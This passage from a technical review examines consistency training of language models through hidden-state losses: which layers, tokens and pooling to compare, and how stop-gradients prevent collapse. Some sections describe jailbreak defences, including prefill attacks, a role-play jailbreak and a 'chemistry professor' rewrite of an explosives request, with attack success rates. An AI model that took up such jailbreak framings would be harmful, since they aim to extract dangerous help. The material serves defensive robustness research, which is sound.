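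A second test added a method's direction to the original model's activations, then subtracted the resulting shift from the residual stream at a later layer. This removed almost all of the effect on the answer, for BCT as well as the other methods. Gautam and colleagues take this as evidence that the residual stream carries the correction, but the architecture nearly guarantees the result. Later layers receive their input through the residual stream, so cancelling the whole shift at the last token restores the input they would have received without the added direction. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the methods share a mechanism.

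Gautam and colleagues ran a patching experiment on prompts where the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and a model trained with a hidden-layer loss answered correctly. They copied the trained model's residual stream at the last prompt token, after a single layer, into the original model. Copying it from the ACT model at layer 26 corrected 78% of the answers. Patching at layers 22 to 32 corrected the most answers, and patching at early layers corrected very few.

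Layer 26, which Gautam and colleagues call a middle layer, is about three quarters of the way up a 34-layer model. By then the last token's state may already encode most of the answer, so copying it could transfer a result computed in earlier layers. The experiment shows that the information behind the correction is present by layer 26, but not that training should target that layer or that earlier layers contributed nothing.

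The contrast between BCT and the other methods is also hard to interpret because BCT did not fix the behaviour in this model. In Gautam and colleagues' main results, it left BRR on MMLU at 0.524, compared with 0.520 before training, so its states had little improvement to transfer. A BCT run that worked might have produced a direction closer to the others. The similarity among the three hidden-layer methods does not depend on this comparison and is better supported. Gautam and colleagues caution that they have not established a complete causal mechanism or shown that the pattern holds for other models and threats.

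The similarity suggests that, at least for wrapped prompts, the choice between residual stream, MLP and attention matters less than it might seem. The practical differences may come from how easy each loss is to optimise.

### When the pair has different words: translations

Translation is an extreme case of paraphrase, since two sentences can mean the same thing and share almost no tokens. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, aligned the representations of translated sentences to help a model apply a skill in languages for which it had no task training.

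They first measured how well existing models matched translations at each layer. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and used the resulting vector to search for the sentence's translation among candidates in another language. Across 35 languages, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B found the right translation most often in the middle layers. Languages with higher retrieval scores also tended to gain more from fine-tuning in other languages, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen.

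The models were then fine-tuned on a task with an added contrastive loss, which also pushes unrelated sentences apart. The loss compared hidden states at only one layer, but LoRA matrices were present throughout the model, so this experiment too varied where hidden states were compared, not where the LoRA matrices were placed. The layers tested on Llama were 8, 16 and 32.

One task was to extract details such as times and dates from spoken commands. On languages without task training, ordinary fine-tuning gave an F1 score (a standard measure of extraction accuracy) of 60.2. Applying the alignment loss raised this to 61.7 at the middle layer (16) and 62.0 at the top layer (32), but lowered it to 58.0 at layer 8. The other task was machine translation, scored with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. On new languages, the score rose from 79.6 to 80.7 with layer 16, 80.2 with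 layer 32 and 80.1 with layer 8. Liu and Niehues prefer the middle layer because its gains were more even across languages. Adding a second layer to the loss helped with extraction but not with translation.

The placement also changed how far the alignment spread. With the loss at layer 16, translations became easier to match at that layer and at several layers before it. With the loss at layer 32, the improvement was mostly confined to that final layer, even though the gradient could reach every earlier layer. With the loss at layer 8, matching improved little at any layer. Liu and Niehues suggest that the lower layers process basic features of the text rather than its meaning.

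Better performance did not always come with better matching. On the extraction task, alignment raised Llama's average retrieval accuracy from 39.4% to 73.2%. Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 21%, yet its score on new languages rose by 1.8 points. Either something other than a general increase in similarity helped Qwen, or retrieval across all 20 languages was too coarse a measure to detect what changed.

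### When only the reasoning differs

In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found their best results at the last layer. Their method, Hidden-Align, compares different correct solutions to the same prompt, so it concerns the model's reasoning rather than robustness to wording. The model generates ten solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. Reinforcement learning then makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. Hidden-Align adds a small loss that increases the cosine similarity between the correct solutions' hidden states at the token just before the marker that introduces the boxed answer.

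On Qwen3 4B, this raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 52.0% to 58.2%. Models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters gained 3.8 and 5.4 points. For the ablations, Wang and colleagues used four of the benchmarks, on which ordinary reinforcement learning scored 41.7%:

| Setting changed | Results |
|---|---|
| Layer, out of 36 | 16: 43.9%; 24: 43.9%; 28: 43.2%; 32: 44.2%; 36: 49.7% |
| Position | just before the boxed answer: 49.7%; other positions: 41.0–43.9% |
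| Direction of the loss | correct solutions together: 49.7%; all solutions together: 42.6%; all solutions apart: 45.3% |
| Weight | 0.0001: 42.9%; 0.0005: 43.8%; 0.001: 49.7%; 0.005: 40.4% |

Pushing all solutions apart, the opposite of what Hidden-Align intends, still gained 3.5 points over the baseline, so the gains of about two points at the intermediate layers are too small to count as evidence for alignment there. The last layer's gain of eight points is much larger. But the same 49.7% from one training run appears in every row of the table, so a lucky run would make all four choices look better than they are. The gains at the other two model sizes make luck a less likely explanation for the method's overall gains, but those runs used only the last layer and do not test the choice of depth.

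Wang and colleagues explain the result by how similarity varies along a solution. In the last layer, the states of different correct solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 during the reasoning, 0.84 just before the boxed answer and more than 0.9 within the answer. In shallower layers, similarity depended much less on position. They argue that the states at the chosen point are similar enough to build on but still have enough variation to remove. They also tried matching the logits, the scores for each possible next token, which the model calculates from the last hidden state. This gave almost none of the benefit, averaging 42.6% on the same four benchmarks, so the hidden-state loss did more than match outputs.

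The model uses a token's state after the last layer only to predict the next token, and no later token can attend to it. Aligning that state can therefore improve the answer that follows only by changing weights that other tokens also use. When ACT compares last-layer states over a shared suffix of 50 tokens, 49 of those states have no effect on the model's reply, because only the final prompt token predicts a word of it. Penalising differences in those 49 states still sends a gradient to the layers below, but the differences themselves are harmless.

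### Why the best depth may depend on the pair

Hidden states in models with no alignment training suggest a reason for these disagreements. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models and three vision-language models the same text or image after two different instructions, such as a request for the topic and a request for the emotion. They compared the last input token's hidden states at each layer. On their scale, the difference grew almost steadily with depth, from below 0.01 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1.

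Like wrapped prompts, Cheng and Kriegeskorte's pairs put different opening text before identical content. The shared words have nearly the same hidden states in the early layers, but the opening text affects them more with each layer of attention. The growing difference is useful in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's pairs, because the two instructions call for different answers, but training on wrapped prompts is meant to remove it. Since the shared words should mean the same thing in both wrapped and unwrapped prompts, their states can be matched at every layer without removing information the model needs. This is consistent with the good results from matching all layers in MLPCT and ACT.

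Liu and Niehues's translations follow another pattern, with similarity low near the input, highest in the middle and lower again near the output. Early layers have to represent the different words in each translation. A loss there trains the model to remove a distinction it may need, which could explain why aligning at layer 8 gave the worst results for extracting details. Near the output, a model that must reply in different languages has to prepare different tokens.

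Paraphrases in the same language probably fall between wrapped prompts and translations. The early layers encode their different wording, so matching there is likely to be wasteful or harmful. The middle layers should represent much the same request. At the last prompt token, the late layers should be preparing the same answer, so it is reasonable to match them there too. In the failure that Yu and colleagues traced, the paraphrase drifted towards the wrong answer in the later layers, and a loss confined to the middle layers might have missed it. This suggests starting with the middle layers and adding the late layers at the last token, but it is an inference from other kinds of pair, and the results for translation show that the best depth can change with the task.

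*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses true paraphrases but applies its loss to the model's output, so its experiment concerns which layers to train rather than which to match. MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, sometimes changed its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray when the question was reworded. It answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a confident yes and "Is pleural fluid present?" with a weak no.

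In one example, the researchers traced part of the shift between yes and no to a feature in layer 17 that reacted to how the question was framed. Removing that feature's contribution recovered 28% of the shift, compared with an average of 8% for randomly chosen features. They therefore trained layers 15 to 19 with a loss that rewarded both consistent and correct answers. The share of questions whose answer changed fell from 14.6% to 4.4%.

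When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained layers 0 to 10 instead of the five later layers, the difference in the model's preference for yes over no between paraphrases shrank even further. The layer where an interpretability tool finds a fault may not be the best one to train, perhaps because earlier layers can prevent the fault from arising. The comparison is not quite even, because training eleven layers rather than five also adjusts more weights. Sadrieh and Štefánik cite a related approach by Liu and colleagues (2025), which trains only the layers most sensitive to changes in the prompt. Sadanandan and Behzadan's result is a reason to compare layers selected this way with an equal number of earlier layers.

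## Which tokens are compared, and how they are pooled

A hidden-layer loss needs a set of layers and pairs of tokens to compare, but two paraphrases do not come with their tokens paired. One prompt in the dataset of Dasgupta and colleagues is "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats". A paraphrase that replaces "behavior" with "habits" lines up with it word for word. Another paraphrase, "Detail how house cats pursue and capture prey", does not. Its seventh word is "capture" where the original has "cats", and the original has no eighth word to pair with "prey".

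The main options produce quite different comparisons for these two pairs. The table treats each word as one token and ignores the full stops.

| Tokens compared | Paraphrase with "habits" | "Detail how house cats…" |
|---|---|---|
| All positions, with padding at the start | every word with its counterpart, and "behavior" with "habits" | mostly unrelated words, such as "cats" with "prey" |
| Shared words | six words | "cats" only |
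| Shared suffix | "of domestic cats" and the closing template tokens | the closing template tokens |
| Last prompt token | one template token | one template token |
| Answer tokens | the answer, if both prompts come with the same one | the same |
| Pooled vector | one vector per prompt | one vector per prompt |

### Matching every position, or every shared word

Padding the shorter prompt with dummy tokens makes both prompts the same length, so a trainer can compare them position by position. In early experiments, Irpan and colleagues found that training ACT on all token positions "led to divergent behavior", but they give no figures or cause. Their pairs used wrapped prompts, in which at least the question has an exact counterpart.

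This failure contrasts with the success of the patching test, which the paper describes as covering every position. Overwriting the states at every position in effect replaces the variant with the reference, so it hardly matters which tokens are paired. Training has to produce the same states from the variant's own tokens, which may be impossible for some of them.

The reference's first token could be an especially disruptive target, because in many language models the first token of a sequence has a far larger hidden state than the others. If padding at the start shifts the reference to the right, its first token is compared with an ordinary token in the middle of the wrapped prompt. The squared error for that pair would be very large, and training would enlarge the ordinary token's hidden state to reduce it. This could explain the instability, but Irpan and colleagues describe the padding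 only for the patching test and did not investigate the cause.

A trainer can avoid accidental pairs by comparing only the words that both prompts contain. Gautam and colleagues do this with character offsets, which record the characters each token covers. They locate the reference's text inside the wrapped prompt and pair the tokens that cover the same characters. This works wherever the cue appears, because it doesn't depend on counting positions from either end.

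Even an exact match between words can be misleading when comparing paraphrases. In "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", the title comes after the words that ask about authorship, so its hidden state can reflect them. In "*Middlemarch* is the work of which novelist?", the title comes first, and causal attention limits its state to the title and the template tokens before it. When the second question is the variant, the loss on the title could reach zero only if the model represented the authorship question before the words asking it had appeared. The model might learn to do that for every prompt beginning with *Middlemarch*, including one about where the novel is set.

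Swapping the roles, so that "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is the variant, causes the opposite problem. The target is then the title's state with no question before it. Training would remove information about the question from the title's state, although the model may need that information to answer. Matching shared words is therefore safest when the text before them means much the same in both prompts. Wrapped prompts meet this condition if the cue is irrelevant, but a paraphrase that reorders the sentence usually doesn't.

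### Tokens before the first difference

Causal attention also makes some exact matches useless as a training signal. A layer computes each token's new state from the states at that position and earlier ones:

$$h_{\ell,i} = F_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1,1},\; \ldots,\; h_{\ell-1,i}\big)$$

Here $F_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ does, and $h_{0,i}$ is the input vector of token $i$. Suppose two prompts are identical up to token $k-1$ and first differ at token $k$. Their input vectors are the same at every position before $k$, so the first layer produces the same states there. Those states are the second layer's inputs, and the argument repeats for every layer:

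$$h_{\ell,i}(\text{variant}) = h_{\ell,i}(\text{reference}) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every } i < k$$

This holds at the start of training, when the trained and original weights are the same. The squared distance between the states is then zero, and so is its gradient, $2(h - r)$. Cosine distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are also zero with zero gradient, because identical inputs minimize them.

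For the paraphrase with "habits", the words "Describe the hunting" therefore add nothing to the loss at first, and averaging over all six shared words dilutes the signal from the other three, "of domestic cats". The second paraphrase differs starting with its first word, so only the opening template tokens have identical states.

The limit matters most when all the extra text comes at the end, as in prefill attacks. Gautam and colleagues measured how much prefills raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT and 46 after AttCT. They conclude that the hidden-state losses gave almost no training signal. Output matching, which compares predictions at the positions of the added text, reduced the increase to zero.

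For Gemma 3 27B, the increase stayed at 36 points after AttCT but rose to 80 after ACT. A gradient of exactly zero couldn't have changed the model, so something other than the intended signal must have changed it. Rounding errors are one possible cause, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients and can turn very small ones into normal-sized updates.

Tokens before the first difference become useful once the weights have changed, because their states drift from the stored reference states and the loss pulls them back. Shah and colleagues get the same effect by using a harmless prompt as both reference and variant. Gautam and colleagues used MLPCT this way against prefills, as an anchor alongside an output-matching loss. The combination also reduced the increase in compliance to zero, and accuracy on MMLU was 59.2%, compared with 58.6% for output matching alone and 59.4% for the original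 model. The 0.6-point difference from output matching alone is too small to establish that the anchor helped.

Gautam and colleagues also studied a harder case, long conversations in which a user rejects every answer from Gemma 3 27B until its replies resemble expressions of distress. The reference was the question alone, and the variant was the question followed by the conversation. Because the question comes first in both, a loss covering only the question would have been zero from the start.

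Gautam and colleagues therefore widened the comparison to include the model's latest reply and the user's latest rejection, a median of 612 tokens, most of which had no counterpart in the reference. The loss fell smoothly during training, but on everyday prompts the share of replies rated highly distressed at turn 20 rose from 62% to between 85% and 90% for the three hidden-state methods. They argue that many different sets of activations satisfied such a poorly defined target, and none corresponded to staying calm. None of their test conditions compared only the closing template tokens, which come after the whole conversation and have an exact counterpart in the reference.

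### The shared suffix

The shared suffix avoids these problems because its tokens are the same in both prompts and come after every difference. Finding it takes only a few lines, which fill in the function that the ACT pseudocode left undefined:

```
def shared_suffix(variant, reference):
    n = 0
    while n < min(length(variant), length(reference))
          and variant[-1 - n] == reference[-1 - n]:
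        n = n + 1
    return last_n_positions(variant, n), last_n_positions(reference, n)
```

Index −1 means the last token, −2 the one before it, and so on. The comparison uses tokens rather than letters. The chat template ends every prompt with the same special token, so the shared suffix is never empty.

Irpan and colleagues found training on the matching suffix more stable than training on all positions, but the suffix leaves out the request when a jailbreak adds text after it. One of their examples asks the model to play a boastful user of the website Quora, then gives a harmful request and ends with a reminder to stay in character. Because of the reminder, the matching suffix includes only template tokens. Irpan and colleagues say this made ACT less effective against such jailbreaks, though it still reduced them. Matching by character offsets would include the request as well, so the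 loss could correct the changes that the opening text causes in the activations of the request's tokens.

A short suffix can still be enough, as Shah and colleagues found with their jailbreak rewrites. In one pair, the reference is a plain request for instructions for making explosives, and the variant comes from a supposed chemistry professor teaching lab safety. The shared suffix consists of six tokens from the template for the model GPT-OSS-20B:

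1. the marker that closes the user's message;
2. the marker that opens a new turn;
3. the word "assistant";
4. a marker for the type of text that follows;
5. the word "analysis", which labels the model's reasoning;
6. the marker after which the reasoning begins.

Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 pairs of this kind, matching only these closing tokens at every layer. Attack success on unseen jailbreaks fell in all five models, and it fell from 62.6% to zero in Qwen3 8B.

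### How template tokens can carry a request

None of those six tokens has anything to do with explosives, but a hidden state contains more than the token's own meaning. All six come after the user's message, so attention can copy information from any part of it into their states. The tokens are identical in both prompts and have the same input vectors, so any difference in their hidden states must come from the text before them.

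For paraphrases, comparing template tokens has an advantage over comparing the words themselves, which the early layers need to keep distinct. The hidden states at the template tokens start out identical and diverge only as attention brings in information from the message. Matching them in the early layers should therefore remove less of the information the model needs.

The model predicts the first token of its reply only from the hidden state at the last of these template tokens. If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reply begins with the answer, the late layers must already favour "George" over "Charlotte" at that position. The hidden states at the other template tokens don't have to determine the answer. They may hold a summary of the request that later tokens can read, or very little, and this may vary between models.

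Shah and colleagues have some evidence that these positions matter for refusal. For jailbreaks that had worked on the original models, they inserted those models' compliant reasoning into the ACT-trained models' replies. The trained models still refused at least 98% of the time. In a harder test on Qwen3 8B, they also inserted the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the trained model refused all 82 requests. The researchers infer that ACT sets the decision to refuse before the reasoning starts.

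That inference is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the six tokens. LoRA changed weights that the model uses at every position, including in its reply, and the reply tokens can also attend directly to the user's message. Copying the trained states at only those six positions into the original model would be a more direct test.

The steering vectors that Shah and colleagues computed at these tokens gave mixed results on models other than Qwen3 8B. The vector for Qwen3 1.7B worked, but it also made the model refuse 56% of harmless requests. In the other three models, the vectors produced only part of the effect. The average change at the template tokens therefore contains a usable refusal signal in some models but only a crude one in others. Shah and colleagues did not establish which of the token positions matter.

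### What a match at the end cannot guarantee

If training made the last prompt token's states identical for two paraphrases at every layer, the model would assign the same probabilities to the first token of its reply to each. When generating the second token, however, the model can attend to the user's words, which still differ, so the two replies could diverge.

For a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, a match at the last token would be enough. It may not be enough for longer answers, because the model could go back to the original wording instead of relying on the matched tokens. A long shared suffix reduces this risk for wrapped prompts, since it can cover the whole question and leave only the cue unmatched, but for a paraphrase, nearly all the user's text remains outside the comparison.

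The experiment on rewritten jailbreaks is the closest that published ACT experiments come to testing true paraphrases. It shows that the loss can change behaviour when the prompts share almost no text, and that a trainer doesn't have to pair up their words. But the rewrites change more than the wording. A professor's question about lab safety is not quite the same request as a plain demand for instructions, and an attacker wrote it to get a different response.

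The desired response was also a refusal in every pair, whereas the answers to ordinary questions vary from one question to another. For their paraphrases, the template tokens would have to carry the particular answer or the information needed to find it. The jailbreak results do not show whether six tokens are enough for that.

### Last-token and mean pooling

Pooling reduces all the tokens under comparison to one vector per prompt, so the two prompts no longer need the same length or order. Suppose that at one layer the variant has states $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ and the reference has states $r_1, \ldots, r_m$. Last-token pooling keeps only the final state of each:

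$$L_{\text{last}} = \| h_n - r_m \|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{last}}}{\partial h_n} = 2(h_n - r_m), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{last}}}{\partial h_i} = 0 \;\text{ for } i < n$$

The gradient is zero for the other tokens' states at the layer where the trainer measures the loss. It still reaches their states in earlier layers indirectly, because attention used those states to compute $h_n$.

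Mean pooling averages the states before comparing them:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j$$

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \| \bar h - \bar r \|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{mean}}}{\partial h_i} = \frac{2}{n}\,(\bar h - \bar r)$$

The gradient does not depend on $i$, so every token receives the same gradient, including tokens before the first difference, whose states were already identical in the two prompts. In the paraphrase with "habits", the words "Describe the hunting" would receive the same gradient as "habits". The change to their states could then affect every other prompt that begins with those words.

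Averaging can also hide a difference completely. Suppose the variant has two tokens with states $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the reference has states $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. Both averages are $(1, 1)$, so the mean-pooled loss and its gradient are zero. A comparison by position gives a different result:

$$\|(2,0) - (0,2)\|^2 = 2^2 + (-2)^2 = 8, \qquad \|(0,2) - (2,0)\|^2 = (-2)^2 + 2^2 = 8$$

The average loss over the two positions is 8, and the last-token loss is also 8. Whether the loss should ignore the swap depends on what the order means. Ignoring it may be right if a paraphrase has only moved a phrase, but not if the swap changes the meaning, as it does between "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Alice". In a real model, each state reflects the text before it, so order has some effect on the states and the differences rarely cancel this exactly.

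In the example, the states $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$ would also satisfy the mean-pooled target, which is much weaker than matching by position. For 50 pairs of tokens whose states have 4,096 entries each, matching by position compares 204,800 pairs of numbers, while matching the means compares 4,096. The weaker target lets the model represent different wordings differently, as it probably should, but it also lets the model lower the loss without processing the two requests more alike.

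### Length, padding and very large states

The mean of a prompt's token states depends on how many tokens of each kind the prompt contains, and very large states increase this effect. Suppose the first token always has the state $(100, 0)$ and every other token has $(0, 2)$. A reference with four tokens has the mean $(25, 1.5)$, and a variant with one more token has $(20, 1.6)$. The squared-distance loss between these means is 25.01, 25 of which comes from dividing the same large state by five rather than four.

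The gradient on each of the variant's tokens is

$$\frac{2}{5}\,(-5,\; 0.1) = (-2,\; 0.04)$$

Gradient descent would therefore increase the first entry of every token's state to make up for a difference in length that has nothing to do with meaning. Leaving the first token out of both averages solves the problem here, since both means become $(0, 2)$. A trainer can do this by averaging only over the user's words, which also leaves out the fixed template text. Last-token pooling also avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by length, as does pooling over a shared suffix of a few closing tokens, because the suffix doesn't include the first token.

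The model produces hidden states for padding tokens too, so the average must skip them and divide by the number of real tokens. If padding is at the end, the final position may hold a padding token, so last-token pooling has to find the last real one. If padding is at the start, the last real token of every prompt is in the final position, but comparing the other tokens by position produces the mismatches described above.

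Max pooling and attention pooling also appear in the literature. Max pooling takes the largest value of each entry over all tokens. In the two-token example it gives $(2, 2)$ for both prompts, so it also hides the swap, and a single token with very large entries can dominate the result. Attention pooling is an average with learned weights. It could in principle give little weight to uninformative tokens, but it adds parameters to train.

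### Which choices published methods make

| Method | Kind of pair | States compared |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, Irpan and colleagues | wrapped prompts | each token of the shared suffix |
| ACT, Shah and colleagues | jailbreak rewrites | about six closing template tokens |
| MLPCT and AttCT, Gautam and colleagues | wrapped prompts | each token of the shared text |
| Liu and Niehues | translations | mean over the sentence |
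| Hidden-Align, Wang and colleagues | different solutions to one problem | one token, just before the boxed answer |
| CoIN | alternative task templates | last token, with the answer included |

The methods for wrapped prompts compare tokens one by one, and the others mostly reduce each sequence to a single vector. This difference comes from the data, since tokens are easy to match individually only when one prompt contains the other. Comparing results across methods therefore can't separate the effect of pooling from that of the prompts.

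Only one of these methods comes with a direct comparison of poolings for robustness to rewording. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CoIN, which trains on pairs of prewritten templates that phrase the same task differently. They report in a footnote that the last token's state worked better than average or max pooling, but they give no figures. CoIN's last token comes at the end of the answer, so its state can reflect the answer as well as the prompt. The ranking might change for a loss that stops at the end of the prompt.

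Liu and Niehues chose the mean for translations because sentences in different languages differ in length. Attention pooling worsened performance in their initial experiments, but they give no figures for these either. They did not report testing the last token, so their results don't conflict with those of Yan and colleagues.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested mean and last-token pooling on true paraphrases in existing models, without training any. They replaced part of a prompt's pooled state at layer 3 with the corresponding part from another prompt, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved. A good summary of meaning should produce a small shift when the other prompt is a paraphrase and a large one when it has a different meaning.

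Replacing the last token's state with a paraphrase's caused much smaller shifts than replacing the mean. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, the shift was 0.00004 for the last token and 0.0012 for the mean. Dasgupta and colleagues preferred the last token for this reason, as a conservative choice. But it also responded much less to changes of meaning, with a shift of 0.0009 compared with 0.065. Dividing the shift for a changed meaning by the shift for a paraphrase puts the two methods on the same scale:

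| Model | Mean pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 | 5 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 | 3 |

By this ratio, the mean separates changes of meaning from changes of wording better than the last token does in three of the four models, and in all four when squared error replaces the divergence. The measurements come from a single early layer, where the last token has had few layers in which to take in information from the rest of the prompt, so the result could differ in later layers.

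A pooled vector that summarizes the text better is not necessarily a better training target. If the vector barely changes under paraphrase, the loss is small and training on it changes the model little, even if the model's answers still vary. To find out which kind of pooling works best for paraphrases, researchers would have to train the same model on the same pairs with each kind and compare how often its answers change and how often they are right.

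## Stopping the gradient at the reference prompt

The loss can bring the two prompts' hidden states closer by changing how the model processes the variant or how it processes the reference. Ordinary backpropagation does both. The stop-gradient in ACT's loss blocks the path through the reference, so the loss corrects only the variant's states. The trainer must then decide which weights produce the reference states, such as the current weights, the initial ones or an average of recent ones.

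### Four treatments of the reference

Take one layer and one pair of matched tokens. Let $h^\theta$ be the variant's state and $r^\theta$ the reference's state when the model has weights $\theta$. The matrices $J_h$ and $J_r$ hold the derivatives of these two states with respect to the weights. For squared error, the four designs have these gradients:

| Design | Loss | Gradient with respect to $\theta$ |
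|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | $\lVert h^\theta - r^\theta \rVert^2$ | $2\,(J_h - J_r)^\top (h^\theta - r^\theta)$ |
| Moving reference | $\lVert h^\theta - \operatorname{sg}[r^\theta] \rVert^2$ | $2\,J_h^\top (h^\theta - r^\theta)$ |
| Frozen reference | $\lVert h^\theta - r^{\theta_0} \rVert^2$ | $2\,J_h^\top (h^\theta - r^{\theta_0})$ |
| Slow copy | $\lVert h^\theta - \operatorname{sg}[r^{\xi}] \rVert^2$ | $2\,J_h^\top (h^\theta - r^{\xi})$ |

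The symmetric design has no stop-gradient, so its gradient includes $J_r$. A moving reference is detached with a stop-gradient, but the current model recomputes it at every step. A frozen reference always comes from the initial weights $\theta_0$.

The slow copy is a second set of weights, $\xi$, that follows the model at a distance. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, used one to train image models. Their method, BYOL, updates the copy after each training step:

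$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\,\xi + (1 - \tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0$ the copy is the current model, which gives a moving reference, and with $\tau = 1$ it never changes, which gives a frozen one. BYOL starts $\tau$ at 0.996 and raises it to 1 during training.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the reference state was $(3, 4)$ and the variant state was $(4, 3)$. Without a stop-gradient, the reference has a gradient of its own, $2(r - h) = (-2, 2)$. One step of size 0.25 takes the variant to $(3.5, 3.5)$, as before, but now also moves the reference:

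$$(3, 4) - 0.25\,(-2, 2) = (3.5, 3.5)$$

The loss is now zero, whereas it was 0.5 after the same step with a stop-gradient. But the reference has moved halfway to where the variant started. If $(3, 4)$ led to a correct answer and $(4, 3)$ to a wrong one, the model may now fail on the prompt it used to get right.

The three designs with a stop-gradient differ only after the first step, since all their weights are equal at the start. The earlier extension of the example, in which one matrix of weights produces both states from inputs with an overlap of 0.8, makes the difference visible. Repeated steps of size 0.25 on the matrix have these results:

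| Design | Variant after one step | Reference in the current model after one step | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | (3.9, 3.1) | (3.1, 3.9) | both at (3.5, 3.5) |
| Moving reference | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.6, 4.4) | both at (−1, 8) |
| Frozen reference | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.6, 4.4) | variant at (3, 4), reference at (2.2, 4.8) |
| Slow copy | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.6, 4.4) | both at (−1, 8), but later |

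With a moving reference, each step moves the variant halfway to the reference, but the same weight update moves the reference 0.8 times as far in the same direction. The gap therefore shrinks by only a tenth per step, and the two converge at $(−1, 8)$, far from where either started. A slow copy delays this but does not prevent it. If the two inputs had no overlap, the update would not move the reference, and the result would be the same as with a frozen one.

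Freezing the reference state gives the variant a fixed target, so its state reaches exactly $(3, 4)$. The current model's state for the reference prompt still drifts, though, unless something like Shah and colleagues' harmless-prompt term limits this. When the loss in the example reaches zero, the squared distance between the current model's states for the two prompts has fallen only from 2 to 1.28.

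### Why a constant is a solution

Suppose a model gave every prompt the same hidden state, $c$. The symmetric loss would then be

$$\lVert c - c \rVert^2 = 0$$

for every pair, which is the lowest value it can take. Researchers call this outcome collapse. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a collapsed model from one that has learned which prompts mean the same thing.

A frozen reference removes this solution as long as the reference prompts had different states to begin with. If $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ are the frozen states of $N$ references and $\bar r$ is their mean, the best that a constant can do is

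$$\min_c \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert c - r_k \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \bar r - r_k \rVert^2$$

For two references at $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$, the best constant is $(4, 2)$, with a loss of 5, while a model that matches each variant to its own reference has a loss of zero. The protection is weaker when the references are alike. In jailbreak training every reference leads to a refusal, so their states at the closing tokens may be close together, and a model that refused everything might have a fairly low loss.

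The model can still collapse when the reference is recomputed during training. If it maps every prompt to the same vector $c$, the recomputed target is also $c$, so the loss and its gradient are both zero and the loss does not move the model away from collapse. The same is true when the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, once the copy has caught up. The stop-gradient does change how the model is updated, because no gradient pulls the reference towards the variant. Training may therefore never reach the constant solution, but only experiments can show whether it does. Contrastive losses penalise the constant solution directly.

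### What happened in image models

The best-known experiments on this question come from computer vision. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained an image network called SimSiam from random weights and without labels. Training randomly alters each image in two ways, such as by changing its crop and colours, and uses a loss that falls as the network's representations of the two versions become more similar. A small network, the predictor, transforms one version's representation before the comparison, and a stop-gradient is applied to the other version's representation.

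Chen and He tested what the network had learned by training a simple classifier on its representations to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The classifier's accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, which is no better than guessing. Without the stop-gradient, the loss immediately fell to its minimum and the network collapsed, giving the same output for every image.

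The stop-gradient was not sufficient by itself. When Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. Part of the reason is algebraic. SimSiam uses each version of the image as the target for the other and adds the two losses. With squared error and no predictor, this gives

$$\lVert h - \operatorname{sg}[r] \rVert^2 + \lVert \operatorname{sg}[h] - r \rVert^2$$

and its gradient is

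$$2\,J_h^\top (h - r) - 2\,J_r^\top (h - r) = 2\,(J_h - J_r)^\top (h - r)$$

Summing the loss in both directions, with a stop-gradient on the reference each time, gives the gradient of the symmetric loss, so the stop-gradients have no effect. This is an easy mistake to make when training on paraphrases, because neither wording is the obvious reference and it seems fair to use both. The algebra doesn't fully explain why SimSiam fails without its predictor, because a version that used only one direction also failed without it.

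Other ways of keeping the target steady also helped. Chen and He reached 55.0% without a predictor by using a moving average of each image's past representations as the target. They also tried keeping the predictor, computing the targets in advance and holding them fixed for several steps. All of these versions worked, and holding the targets for 10 or 100 steps gave better results than recomputing them at every step.

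The effect of the slow copy depends heavily on the other settings. Grill and colleagues first reported 0.3% accuracy when they replaced BYOL's slow copy with the current network. Chen and He note that a later version of the BYOL paper reported 66.9% without the copy when the predictor learned ten times faster. In *BYOL for Audio* (2022), which applied the method to sound, using the current network as the target lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. However, Grill and colleagues found that a method with a slow copy but no predictor collapsed when they removed its classification loss.

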